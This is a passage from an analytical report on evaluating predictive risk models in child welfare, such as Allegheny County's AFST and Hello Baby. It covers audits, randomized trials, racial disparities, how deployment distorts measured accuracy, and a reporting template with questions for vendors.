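The AFST's low-risk rule originally covered referrals where the highest score was 10 or less and every child was at least 12. The removal rate among these test referrals was 7.6%, so closing them without an investigation makes sense only if a missed removal is less than about 12 times as bad as a needless investigation. The county has since widened the rule to scores of 12 or less and children as young as seven, according to the audit and the county's *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024). The 7.6% does not apply to this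 larger group, which includes younger children and higher scores.

### The audit and the county's response

The auditors obtained the county's records and model weights and tested how such choices affected families. The high-risk rule would have labeled 33% of Black households in the data high-risk, compared with 20% of other households. Black households also scored higher on average than other households of the same size, so family size does not fully explain the gap. Among referrals naming five or more people, the rule recommended investigating 47.4% of Black households and 30% of the others.

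The audit's strongest evidence is that the choice of which records a model uses can matter even when it hardly changes the AUC. When the auditors retrained the model without juvenile probation data, the AUC went from 0.739 to 0.737, but the share of families with a probation history who were labeled high-risk fell by more than 10%. Leaving out facts that a family can never change, such as whether a parent had ever been in the county jail, also gave an AUC of 0.737. In another test, whether the alleged perpetrator had a behavioral health history changed the score by up to three points when the records otherwise matched, which is enough to move a child from 15 to 18 and trigger the rule.

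The auditors also criticize the developers for generally reporting results for individual children when the county gives each household a single score or label. This is fair for the AUC, but the 2019 report gives the high-risk rule's PPV and TPR by referral. The gap between 33% and 20% also doesn't establish that flags are wrong more often for Black households, because removal rates may differ too. The auditors say they did not set out to decide whether the tool is fair. They mostly examined a version in use in 2021, though they believe several of the same design choices remain in its successor. Two of the nine auditors listed in HRDAG's *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* (2023), Marissa Gerchick and Aaron Horowitz, also co-wrote *The Misuse of AUC*, so the two critiques are not fully independent.

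The auditors asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 and had received none when they published. The county's 2024 summary mentions frequent overrides, which matter because the audit's percentages describe what the tool would recommend, not whom the county investigated. But the overrides do not resolve the auditors' objections to using the highest score or records that families cannot change.

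Rittenhouse and colleagues, two of whom helped develop the tool, found that introducing the AFST reduced racial disparities in screening decisions and removals. The tool can reduce disparities even if the rule flags Black households more often, because screeners may have treated households even more unequally by race without it.

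## Testing whether flagging improves on current practice

Net benefit counts every correct flag as a gain, which assumes that the agency then does something useful for the family. An agency cannot test that assumption with data from before the program starts. A model can rank families well and still change nothing, because staff may already know about the families it flags, or the help on offer may not work.

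Wisconsin, for example, gives schools a prediction of how likely each middle-school pupil is to graduate on time. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023), Juan Perdomo and colleagues examined nearly a decade of data and found that the system sorted pupils accurately by their risk of dropping out. To test whether the predictions helped pupils, they compared those just above and just below a risk cut-off, who should have been otherwise similar. The higher-risk label may have raised graduation rates slightly, but the estimate was also consistent with no effect. The researchers argued that the state could target help about as well by choosing schools and districts, without scoring individual pupils.

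A fair test compares outcomes under the model with what would happen to the same families without it. Per 10,000 births, Hello Baby flags 98 children whom a court would otherwise remove. Suppose the visits prevent one in ten of those removals, and doctors and midwives would have referred 60 of the 98 families anyway. The program would then prevent about ten removals, but only about four of those would be due to the model. The model's contribution would be even smaller if the midwives would also have referred some of the 83 families it misses.

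The families at highest risk also don't always gain the most from help. Every 500 offers reach 98 future removals in the Priority tier but about 16 in the Family Center tier. If visits prevented one removal in 20 in the Priority tier and one in three in the Family Center tier, 500 offers would prevent about five removals in either tier. A model trained to predict removal does not estimate what share of removals visits would prevent in each tier.

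### Danish caseworkers and their own decisions

Rosholm, Bodilsen and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive risk modeling for child maltreatment detection and enhanced decision-making*, tried to compare a model with caseworkers on past data. They started from 195,639 referrals to Danish child protection services in 2016 and 2017. They predicted removal within four months, the legal limit for an investigation, which followed 3.35% of the test referrals. Their best model had an AUC of 0.873 with all the government register data they included, and 0.859 with roughly the data caseworkers may see.

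These figures don't show whether the model or the caseworkers are better at recognizing danger. The outcome is the child protection service's own decision, so by this measure the caseworkers are always right. A high AUC means their decisions are predictable from the records.

To look for caseworkers' mistakes, the researchers took referrals where the service did nothing within four months and counted an error if it intervened in the following eight. They found errors in 15.2% of these referrals. They write in the introduction that more than 60% of the errors had scores in the top fifth, but their results table supports this only for cases where the child was later removed from home, which were about a fifth of the errors. Most of the other later interventions were milder preventive services. Across all later interventions, 31% had scores in the top fifth, compared with 20% for a random ranking.

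The same table allows a rough estimate of the PPV. About 16% of the referrals that caseworkers left alone had scores in the top fifth, and about 12% of those led to a removal in the next eight months, compared with 3.2% of all referrals left alone. A second look at the high-scoring group would therefore find more children whom the service later removed, but nearly nine in ten flags would be false positives if the outcome is removal within eight months.

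This comparison favors the model. Some later removals presumably followed new events that no caseworker could have foreseen. The comparison also leaves out the model's misses. About a quarter of the referrals that led to removal within four months scored below the top fifth. In a fairer test, the model and the caseworkers would flag the same number of referrals, and both would be evaluated on an outcome that neither determines, such as later injuries.

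### Simple rules

The 2025 Hello Baby paper compared the model with two simpler ways of choosing families, using death or near-death as the outcome. Choosing young mothers, or choosing families at random from those on Medicaid, gave relative risks of 2.8 to 3.3, compared with 5.5 for the model. If each simpler method had flagged 5% of births, as the model did, it would have found about 12 to 14 of the 93 events in the cohort, compared with 21 for the model.

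The model did better than these alternatives, but they were weak. Choosing at random among families on Medicaid does not distinguish between them, and a county that holds records of earlier removals has little reason to rely on the mother's age alone. A short checklist that combined her age with a few facts about the parents' history would be a much harder test. The margin is also uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the model's relative risk starts at 3.4.

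The Danish results suggest that a short checklist could perform nearly as well as a more complex model. A regression with only seven variables had an AUC of about 0.82. Six of the seven concerned the child's past contact with the service, so a checklist like this would have little information about children with no history. Among these children, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.22 for the best model restricted to caseworkers' information and 0.07 for a simpler regression, though the test included only about 116 removals. Newborns have no history of their own either, so a checklist for Hello Baby would have to rely on their parents' records.

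*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes Structured Decision Making as the most common risk assessment system in child protection. Workers answer standard questions and the system adds up points, typically with the same weights everywhere. An agency that uses it should test any new model against it on the same referrals and at the same flag rate. The agency should also try refitting the weights to local data, since that might achieve much of the new model's improvement at less cost.

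### Before and after the AFST

Studies of past data can't show how staff will use a score. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) compared about 31,000 children referred in Allegheny County before the AFST with about 34,000 referred after it. It used an interrupted time series, which checks whether an outcome departs from its earlier trend when a policy begins.

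An investigation counted as accurate if it led to further action, or if someone reported the child again within 60 days. A decision not to investigate counted as accurate if nobody reported the child again in that time. The tool and the policies introduced with it increased accuracy for investigated children, but part of the gain faded, and faster for Black children. Accuracy may have fallen slightly for children whom the county did not investigate. The share of referrals that the county investigated had been falling, and that decline stopped.

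The definition of accuracy is weak because it counts an investigation as accurate even if the investigator finds nothing and a neighbor calls again a month later. The county also changed other rules at the same time, including one that required a home visit before closing any referral with a child under seven. It lowered that age to four. Most of the small loss of accuracy was among children aged four to six, so this change may have caused it.

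The second evaluation, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023), covered a later version of the AFST. The abuse reports that the county must investigate whatever their score served as a useful comparison group. The table shows changes from the period before the AFST. The two percentage changes in case openings come from a summary by Allegheny County (2024).

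| Outcome after an investigation | Referrals the score could affect | Abuse reports with mandatory investigation |
|---|---|---|
| County opens a case | Down 20% | Down 18.4% |
| New referral within 180 days | Down 1.2 percentage points | No significant fall |
| Removal within 180 days | Down 2.7 percentage points | Down 1.5 percentage points |

Case openings fell by 20% among referrals the AFST influenced, but they fell almost as much among referrals it did not influence, and the county attributes that fall to other changes in policy and practice. For removals, subtracting the change in the second group from the change in the first leaves a fall of 1.2 percentage points. This figure measures the tool's effect only if nothing else affected the two groups differently. That is a strong assumption, because the later period, October 2019 to March 2021, included the first year of the COVID-19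 pandemic. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince warn that they cannot fully separate the tool's effect from the policy changes or the pandemic.

### Racial gaps and missed cases

Rittenhouse and colleagues asked whether the AFST changed the difference in how the county treated Black and white families. They used 79,725 referrals from 2010 to 2019 and scored those from 2013 onward with one version of the model, so that changes to the formula could not affect the comparison. Before the tool, the county investigated referrals involving Black children 10.9 percentage points more often than those involving white children. After the county adopted the tool, the gap narrowed by 3.3 points. Among referrals scoring 18 to 20, it narrowed by 6.0 points, about 65% of the earlier gap in that group.

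The gap in removals within three months shrank by 1.7 points, or 48%, when the researchers used the mandatory abuse investigations as a comparison group. That estimate is statistically significant only at the 10% level. The overall screening gap widened again in later years, although the improvement among high-risk referrals lasted. Part of the change probably came from investigating more high-risk white families, so a narrower gap doesn't necessarily mean the county investigated fewer Black families.

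They also found fewer missed cases, defined as referrals that staff did not investigate but that led to a removal within six months. These fell from 1.5% to 1.2% of referrals involving white children and from 3.0% to 2.7% of those involving Black children. (They call these false negative rates, but the denominator is all referrals, not only those that led to a removal.) Investigations that led to no removal also became less common, falling by about 4% in both groups. This suggests that staff chose better rather than simply investigating more referrals, which would also reduce missed cases. Among the highest-risk referrals, investigations that led to no removal increased, as expected from a rule that makes investigation the default.

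These results depend on two assumptions, that removal is a fair sign of danger and that nothing else changed the racial gap in 2016. The evidence for the second is reasonably good, because the gap had shown no consistent trend before the tool came into use.

*Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being* (Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey, 2025) tested whether the extra investigations helped children by comparing those just above and just below the score at which investigation becomes the default. Those just above had fewer injuries and more preventive care in the following two months, and their parents were more likely to go to jail. This is encouraging evidence about investigations near the threshold, but it does not show that the AFST chooses families better than a screener would.

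### Randomized trials

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a randomized trial in a large Colorado county, is the most informative study of a score in use. For 17 months from November 2020, teams deciding which reports to investigate could see a risk score only for randomly chosen households. The trial covered 4,681 children. The model predicted removal within two years and had an AUC of 0.76, the same as the second AFST.

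The researchers used hospital records to measure harm. They combined six kinds of visit into one index, including visits for injuries and exposure to drugs. They ignored the first 30 days because an investigation can itself lead to a doctor's visit.

Access to the score lowered the harm index by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Injury admissions fell by 21%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 2%. The researchers specified the six kinds of visit in the index in advance, but not how to combine them. All six moved in the right direction, though none was significant at the 5% level by itself. This is promising evidence of a benefit, but not a precise estimate of its size.

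Having the score did not lead teams to investigate more families, or more of the families with high scores. But the children they chose not to investigate came to less harm later than equivalent children in the control group, and investigators found existing injuries more often in the children they did visit. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score gave teams a quick summary of a family's history, leaving them more time to consider the new allegation, which the model did not use. Teams mentioned custody, siblings and recent changes in their notes more often when the score was available.

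An evaluator who checked only whether staff followed the score would have concluded that it had no effect. The researchers also simulated a policy of investigating the 30% of children with the highest scores. They assumed, in the model's favor, that children whom the teams would have investigated but the policy would not would come to no extra harm. Under realistic assumptions about how much an investigation helps, this policy still did no better than the teams with access to the score.

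The trial detected no change in removals, but it had only about a 20% chance of detecting a 15% change. The score appeared to remove a large gap in investigations between low-scoring Black children and other low-scoring children, but this evidence is also weak because only 170 children in the trial were Black.

A second trial had a different result for removals. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, randomized access to a score across 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors were deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny. Access to the score increased foster placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and it reduced later maltreatment reports. Some of that reduction could have occurred because children in foster care no longer lived in the home that prompted the first report. The researchers found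 no evidence that the score widened racial disparities.

Other studies of scores in use are less encouraging. Haim and Vaithianathan studied a western US county whose software could display the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. In about 130,000 records, access to the score led staff to investigate fewer low-risk referrals, though this reduction faded with time. It did not change how often they investigated higher-risk referrals. A 2022 evaluation of Rapid Safety Feedback, the system that Illinois abandoned, found no reduction in severe maltreatment among children already known to one state's agency, according to Rosholm and colleagues.

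The trials provide evidence that a score can help, at least where staff use it alongside their own judgment. They don't justify expecting the same benefit from another program just because its AUC is similar. None of these trials tested an offer of voluntary help to families with newborns, so they provide little evidence about whether Hello Baby works.

### Why performance figures change after a program starts

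Northampton's result raises a problem for anyone monitoring a model in use. The model will look more accurate at predicting removals if its scores lead to more removals among high-scoring children, and less accurate if services prevent removals.

The next table applies this to Hello Baby. The first row shows the original test. In the second, services prevent half of the removals among flagged families. In the third, visitors prevent no removals, but they watch flagged families more closely, and their reports lead to 49 additional removals. The last row combines the two effects.

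| Effect of the program | Removals among 500 flagged children | Removals among 9,500 unflagged children | PPV | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 83 | 19.6% | 54% |
| Services prevent half | 49 | 83 | 9.8% | 37% |
| Closer watching adds 49 | 147 | 83 | 29.4% | 64% |
| Both | 98 | 83 | 19.6% | 54% |

The second row is the best result for families, yet both measures are much worse than in the original test. An official who saw the TPR fall to 37% might decide that the model had stopped working and close a program that was keeping 49 more children at home. In the third row, the model appears to have improved, although its scores have not changed. In the last row, neither measure reflects the program's two large effects.

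The AUC for the Priority flag alone also changes, falling from 0.75 to 0.66 in the second row and rising to 0.80 in the third. Calibration changes too, because a family with a predicted risk of 20% now has a true risk of 10% or 30%.

Retraining can make the problem worse. If developers refit the model to outcomes from the second row, families whom the program helped will look like families who never needed it, and the new model may stop flagging similar families. In the third row, the new model would give even more weight to whatever drew attention to those families. Rosholm and colleagues warn that recalibrating a model on outcomes that caseworkers influence can make it appear more accurate without detecting maltreatment any better.

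### Designs that separate prediction from effect

The cleanest solution is to score every family and offer the program to a random selection of those flagged. Removals among flagged families who don't receive an offer show how well the model still predicts, and the difference in removal rates between the two groups shows the offer's effect. Random selection is easiest to defend when the program has too few places for everyone who qualifies.

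Such a trial could be small if the program had a very large effect. If the program halved removals, from 19.6% to 9.8%, the county would need about 200 families in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the effect. If it reduced removals by one fifth, the county would need about 1,500 in each group. At 657 flags a year, enrolling all 3,000 families would take about four and a half years, and the county would then have to wait three years for outcomes.

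Prevention could lower removals while closer watching raises them, and even a randomized trial measures only the net effect. The evaluator needs a second outcome whose recording does not depend on the visitors, such as hospital treatment for serious injuries. If removals rise and serious injuries do not fall, the program may mainly be increasing surveillance. If both fall, it is probably preventing harm. Minor injuries are a less reliable measure because a visitor may encourage parents to take a child to a doctor.

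When a lottery is impossible, the county could compare families just above and just below the Priority threshold. This would estimate the effect for families near the threshold, whose risk is about 11%, but not for those at the top of the list. Doctors can also refer families who score below the threshold, which would weaken the comparison. If a program opens in stages, families in areas it has not yet reached can serve as a comparison group, as long as the county calculates their scores the same way.

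The evaluator should compare all families who were offered visits, including those who refused, with all families who were not. Comparing families who accepted with those who refused is much weaker, because parents who accept may be more worried about their child or more willing to seek help, and either could affect the risk of removal whether or not the visits work.

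## What the evaluation report should contain

An evaluation report should give the figures for what happens to flagged and unflagged families, so that readers don't have to calculate them. The template below starts with the decision and the population because every later number depends on them, and it puts the AUC after the error counts. The last column shows how much of the template the 2025 Hello Baby paper by Vaithianathan and colleagues covers. Where that paper lacks a figure, the third column uses the 2020 methodology report by Vaithianathan and colleagues or a calculation from the published numbers.

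### A template, filled in for Hello Baby

| Item | Why a reader needs it | Hello Baby | In the 2025 paper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision and population | An offer and an investigation need different standards | Which newborns' families to offer the Priority service; 13,155 test births from 2012 to 2015 | Yes |
| Outcome and period | Shows what stands in for harm | Removal for maltreatment before age three | Yes |
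| Base rate | Limits how high the PPV can go | 1.8% | Yes |
| Threshold and flag rate | Determines the workload | Top 5% of scores, or 662 births | Flag rate only, not the predicted risk at the cut-off |
| Four counts | Let a reader recalculate every rate | 132 true positives, 530 false positives, 112 false negatives, 12,381 true negatives | No |
| TPR, TNR, PPV and NPV, with 95% intervals | Describe the errors by outcome and by flag | TPR 54% (48–60%), TNR 95.9% (95.5–96.2%), PPV 20% (17–23%), NPV 99.1% (98.9–99.3%) | TPR and PPV only, with swapped labels and no intervals |
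| Flags per true case | Turns the PPV into a caseload | 5.0 | No |
| AUC | Measures ranking across all thresholds | 0.93 (0.92–0.95) | Yes |
| Calibration plot | Compares predicted with observed risks | Not available | No |
| Net benefit over a stated range | Weighs true flags against false ones | 77 per 10,000 births at a threshold probability of 5%, and 53 at 10%; no official range | No |
| Results by group | Overall figures can hide different error rates | PPV 25% for white children and 16% for non-White children | No |
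| Comparison with current practice | Shows what the model adds | Better than two simple rules; not tested against referrals by doctors and midwives | Simple rules only |
| Monitoring plan | The program changes the outcomes used to judge the model | In 2020 the county promised regular data and an outside evaluation | No |

Some of these entries need more detail than a table can hold. For the outcome, the report should list the alternatives the developers tried. For Hello Baby, they tested child welfare referrals, case openings, removals, and removals for physical abuse alone, over periods such as one, two and five years. They chose removal by age three partly because it gave the greatest separation between high and low risk. That is a reasonable way to choose, but it means the AUC was measured on an outcome selected partly because the model could predict it well.

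The report should also name the version of the model. The 2020 report describes Version I and states that the model was still under revision. The county updated the list of predictors two months after launch. The 2020 report gives an AUC of 0.924 (95% confidence interval 0.912 to 0.936) on 13,155 test births, and the 2025 paper gives 0.93 (0.92 to 0.95) on the same number. The difference is small, but a reader cannot tell whether the model changed or only the calculation.

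Readers also need to know how closely the test resembles current use. Hello Baby's developers tested the model on a random share of the births they had collected for training, a method called internal validation. A harder test would use children born from January 2016 to August 2020, after the original data ended and before the program began. If births and removals continued at their earlier rates, this group would include about 61,000 births and 1,100 removals, enough for a detailed calibration plot.

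### Hello Baby's results by race

The 2025 paper gives no accuracy figures by race, but the 2020 report gives enough data to estimate most of them. The report's removal rates and confidence intervals match 73 removals among 294 flagged white children and 59 among 368 flagged non-white children. These counts add up to the 132 removals and 662 flags in the whole test.

| | White | Non-White |
|---|---|---|
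| Base rate of removal | 1.4% | 3.0% |
| Flag rate | 3.0% | 10.4% |
| PPV (95% confidence interval) | 25% (20–30%) | 16% (12–20%) |
| Flags per true case | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| TPR, estimated | 53% | 55% |
| FPR, estimated | 2.3% | 9.0% |

The last two rows are approximate because they combine PPVs from the test births with base rates and flag rates from the whole cohort.

Vaithianathan and colleagues argue that equal PPVs are the most suitable standard of fairness for a program that offers help. The model does not meet that standard on the outcome it was built to predict, where the PPVs differ by about nine percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 3 to 15).

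The developers acknowledge the gap but give more weight to a broader measure, which counts case openings, homelessness, a mother's jail booking and a mother's death. About 40% of flagged white families and 38% of flagged non-white families had at least one of these. This is some evidence that the two groups have similar needs, but most of the families counted had a case opening, which the agency itself decides.

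The TPRs are nearly equal, so the model flags about the same share of future removals in each group. That is reassuring for a list used to offer help. But among children who stay at home, the model flags non-White children about four times as often as White children. This would be a much more serious problem if the county used the list to choose which families to investigate.

Calibration plots for each group would help explain the difference in PPV. Flagged white families may have higher scores within the top 5%, or the same score may correspond to a different risk in each group. The plots would be imprecise because the test births include only about 134 removals of white children and 107 of non-white children. Van Calster and colleagues cite early recommendations of at least 100 to 200 events for testing a model, and each group barely meets the lower figure.

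### The comparison and the monitoring plan

A comparison with current practice should give the number of cases each method finds with the same number of flags. The 2025 paper instead concludes that, if places are limited, the model is potentially seven times as cost-effective as an indicator of poverty. This figure seems to come from dividing the model's relative risk of removal, 22.2, by the relative risk for randomly chosen Medicaid families, 3.05, which does not give the ratio of cases found. With 5% of births flagged, the model finds 54% of removals, while the Medicaid rule would find about 14%. The model therefore still has a large advantage over a weak alternative, reaching about four times as many future removals with the same number of places.

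Vaithianathan and colleagues note that the cost-effectiveness claim also assumes the program works for families at very high risk. In 2020 the county intended to hire the research organizations Urban Institute and Chapin Hall to evaluate the program. The 2025 paper still describes evaluation as the next step.

The report should include a monitoring plan that specifies who will check the model, how often, on which outcomes, and what result would make the agency change or suspend it. A promise to publish data regularly is not enough. For Hello Baby, the county could report the number of flags, opt-outs and accepted offers every few months, and the number of removals and serious injuries once a year.

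The evaluation report should not rely on predictive accuracy alone. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) warn that a model can have good discrimination or calibration after deployment and still make outcomes worse. For example, staff might withhold help from families with high scores because they think it would be useless. More of those families may then have a child removed, which would make the predictions look correct.

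### What published guidance asks for

The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is the main reporting guideline for medical prediction models. Its 27-item checklist covers both regression and machine learning. Under it, researchers should define the population, predictors and outcome, and explain the sample size and how they handled missing data. They should justify any threshold and describe any correction for class imbalance, including any recalibration afterwards. They should also report performance with confidence intervals, including for important subgroups.

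A study can follow the checklist and still describe a poor model, because the checklist covers only what researchers report. Researchers also choose their own performance measures, so they can follow it without giving a PPV.

Van Calster and colleagues give more specific advice about measures, which the next table summarizes for a model that supports medical decisions. *The Lancet Digital Health* published a later version of their paper in December 2025 as *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*.

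| Advice | Measures and plots |
|---|---|
| Essential | AUC; calibration plot; net benefit with a decision curve, or a similar measure of utility; plot of predicted risks by outcome |
| Optional | TPR and TNR together; PPV and NPV together; ROC and precision-recall curves; summary measures of calibration |
| Inadvisable | Accuracy; balanced accuracy; Youden index; F1; kappa; Matthews correlation coefficient; diagnostic odds ratio; partial AUC; area under the precision-recall curve |

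The template lacks only one essential item, a plot of predicted risks by outcome, which evaluators should add beside the calibration plot. It has one curve for people who had the event and one for people who did not, showing how much the two groups overlap. Hello Baby's tiers show this overlap roughly. Of the children later removed, 54% were in the Priority tier, 43% in the middle tier and 3% in the lowest. Of the other children, 4% were in the Priority tier, 24% in the middle tier and 72% in the lowest.

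F1 is the harmonic mean of the PPV and the TPR. Van Calster and colleagues object that it ignores true negatives and changes if an analyst swaps the outcome labels. Hello Baby's flags have an F1 of 0.29 when removal is the event and 0.97 when staying at home is the event, and a vendor could quote the higher figure without miscalculating.

The two sets of guidance are not independent, since six of the 14 people who wrote the advice on measures also helped write *TRIPOD+AI*. Both concern medicine, so they give less attention to staff workloads and the effects of an unwanted visit than a child welfare agency should. The template therefore adds the four counts and the number of flags per true case. Van Calster and colleagues also recommend publishing the analysis protocol in advance, so that researchers cannot later pick the measure that makes the model look best.

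### Why PPV and TPR still belong in the report

The guidance treats PPV and TPR as optional because wrong probabilities can improve either one. Suppose an agency flags everyone with a predicted risk of at least 10%, and a developer halves every prediction. The agency will then flag only people whose original prediction was at least 20%, so the PPV will probably rise even though the probabilities are worse. Doubling the predictions would raise the TPR instead.

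In Van Calster and colleagues' ovarian tumor example, correcting the model's probabilities lowered its PPV at the 10% threshold from 72% to 61%, but its net benefit hardly changed (0.443 to 0.444). A hospital that compared only the PPVs would have preferred the uncorrected model.

The objection is weaker when an agency flags a fixed number of the highest-ranked families, as Allegheny County does in Hello Baby. If two models each flag 500 families from the same births, the one with more true flags has a higher PPV, a higher TPR and, at any threshold probability, a higher net benefit.

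Net benefit also doesn't show how many families a program would have to contact, which staff and officials need to know to plan for it. At a threshold probability of 10%, a program with 150 true and 870 false flags per 10,000 births would have the same net benefit as Hello Baby but would have to contact about twice as many families.

An agency should use net benefit to decide whether a flag is worth having, and use the four counts, PPV and TPR to describe what the flag will do. Van Calster and colleagues call PPV and NPV more practical than TPR and TNR. In Hello Baby, outreach workers learn that a family qualifies but never see its score, so the PPV for the whole tier is the statement of risk that best fits what they know.

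### Writing the results for officials, courts and families

Officials, courts and families will find the results easiest to follow as natural frequencies, which are counts of people from a stated group, such as 98 of 500 flagged children. A press release about Hello Baby might contain this sentence:

> The model is 93% accurate at identifying newborns who will be abused.

The 93% is the AUC, not the accuracy, and the model predicts removal by a court, not abuse. The sentence also gives no idea of how many flags are false. A better version would be:

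> The model flags 500 of every 10,000 newborns. Without the program, we would expect a court to remove about 98 of those 500 children by age three, while the other 402 stay at home. We would also expect a court to remove about 83 of the 9,500 children the model does not flag.

Officials may prefer annual numbers because they have to pay for the program. Each year, the model would flag about 660 families, of whom about 130 would have a child removed if they got no help. There would be about 110 more removals among families the model did not flag.

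A judge needs to know what the outcome was and how often it happened. The county has said that it will not use Hello Baby's results in child welfare investigations, so they should not reach a court. If an AFST score came up in a case, it would be fair to tell the judge that, of every 100 investigated referrals with a high-risk flag, about 48 led to the removal of at least one child within two years and 52 did not. The score would be poor evidence that a judge should remove a child, because it predicts what earlier judges did in similar cases.

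A letter to a family might say that, of every 100 families the program selected in past data, about 80 did not have a child removed by age three. It should also say that the offer is not a finding of abuse and that the family can refuse it. It should not give the family a personal risk of 20%, because 20% is the average for a group whose risks vary widely.

These statements are easier to compare if they use the same denominator. "20 in 100 flagged children and 1 in 100 unflagged children" is clearer than "1 in 5 and 1 in 114". The report should also give both halves of the count, since "20 in 100 removed" and "80 in 100 not removed" can leave very different impressions.

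### What evaluators actually publish

Published evaluations usually fall well short of this template. *Beware the algorithm* (Burke, Knowles and Ashworth, 2026) screened 5,393 records and found 37 studies of predictive analytics in children's social care. Most of the models came with little information about how developers built them or how often they were wrong. Researchers rarely examined the harms of false positives, although many expected agencies to expand the tools quickly using linked data.

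Ahmed and Shaban (2026) reviewed 14 studies in *Prediction models for maltreatment risk*. Most of the models had moderate to high discrimination, but few studies tested calibration, value for decision-making or performance in a new setting. The 2025 paper on Hello Baby also reports a high AUC but no calibration plot or net benefit.

A 2025 review by Claudia Bull and colleagues used the 2024 *TRIPOD+AI* checklist to assess 11 studies of machine learning in child protection. According to the abstract in the National Children's Advocacy Center's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Child Protection and Child Welfare* (2026), only four studies described models that other researchers could probably reproduce. The reviewers judged every study to have a high or unclear risk of bias. Some of the studies may predate the checklist and so could not have followed it, but missing information is still a problem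 for readers.

*A Systematic Review of Sophisticated Predictive and Prescriptive Analytics in Child Welfare* (Hall, Sage and colleagues, 2023) covered 15 articles. Fewer than half considered ethics, equity or bias, and two did not give enough information to rate the model's performance. The reviewers suggested that the field may need a uniform reporting protocol.

They rated an AUC of 0.90 or more as excellent and one below 0.70 as poor, but warned that these ratings are not comparable across outcomes or datasets. They also found better performance in studies that tested more algorithms. Testing more algorithms may lead to a better model, but reporting the best test result from many models also tends to overstate the chosen model's performance. A report should therefore state how many models the developers tried and which data they used to choose among them. Hello Baby's developers tried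 four alternatives to their final method and found that these added little accuracy.

Researchers combining results across studies often have little besides the AUC to use. Zhu, Pan and Zhao (2025), in *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Risk Assessment Tools in Child Health*, pooled AUCs from 28 studies of 27 tools, with 136,700 participants. The overall AUC was 0.686. It was 0.662 for actuarial tools, which calculate a score from a formula, and 0.580 for checklists that experts had agreed on. Tools that guide a professional's judgment had a higher AUC than both.

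This is useful evidence that typical tools rank families only moderately well, but an agency cannot use it to work out what share of flagged families would have the outcome. If scores were normally distributed with equal spread among families with and without the outcome, a tool with an AUC of 0.686 and an FPR of 5% would have a TPR of about 17%. Its PPV would be about 46% if 20% of families had the outcome, but only 6% if 2% did. The pooled studies covered both general and high-risk populations.

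In a study listed in the National Children's Advocacy Center bibliography, Ka Ho Brian Chor and colleagues matched their measure more closely to the decision. They predicted which young people in one Midwestern state would need a program to keep their foster placements stable. Because they expected the program to have limited capacity, they judged models by the PPV among the 100 young people with the highest predicted need. They tested the models on later periods. According to the abstract, the best model's PPV was ten times the baseline. Readers still need to know the baseline, because a tenfold increase could be from 1% to 10% or from 5% to 50%.

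### When a vendor gives only an AUC, a TPR and a TNR

Suppose a vendor advertises an AUC of 0.93, a TPR of 54% and a TNR of 96%. The TPR and TNR give a likelihood ratio of 13.5 for a flag, but the PPV also depends on the base rate, which the vendor has not given.

| Base rate | True flags per 10,000 people | False flags per 10,000 people | PPV | Flags per true case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 27 | 398 | 6% | 15.7 |
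| 1.8% | 97 | 393 | 20% | 5.0 |
| 5% | 270 | 380 | 42% | 2.4 |
| 20% | 1,080 | 320 | 77% | 1.3 |

An agency can combine the TPR and TNR with its own base rate to get rough estimates of the PPV, NPV, flag rate and net benefit. The estimates are rough because the TPR and TNR may change in a new population. None of these calculations uses the AUC. Here the AUC is well above 0.75, the average of the TPR and TNR, so the vendor calculated it from scores rather than flags.

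If the vendor also gives the flag rate in the test data, a reader can recover the base rate there:

base rate = (flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

With Hello Baby's less rounded figures, the base rate is (5.0% − 4.1%) / (54.1% − 4.1%), or 1.8%. The four counts can then be calculated from the size of the test. Rounding matters a lot when the outcome is rare. With a base rate of 1.8% and a TPR of 54%, a TNR reported as "99%" is consistent with a PPV anywhere from 40% to 66%, because the unrounded TNR could be between 98.5% and 99.5%.

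No calculation from the AUC, TPR and TNR can recover the calibration, the confidence intervals, the results for each group or the results at another threshold. Nor can it show whether the outcome is a good proxy for harm, or whether flagging helps anyone. A buyer should ask the vendor:

1. Whom did you test the model on, what outcome did it predict, and over what period?
2. How many people were in each of the four groups, and can we have the counts by race and for other relevant groups?
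3. Did you choose the threshold before looking at the test results, and is it the one we would use?
4. Did you keep siblings and repeat records together when you separated the test data from the training data?
5. Can we see a calibration plot from data with the real base rate, preferably from an agency like ours?
6. With the same number of flags, how many more cases does the model find than our staff or a short checklist?
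7. Has any agency compared what happened to families with and without the model, and what did it find?
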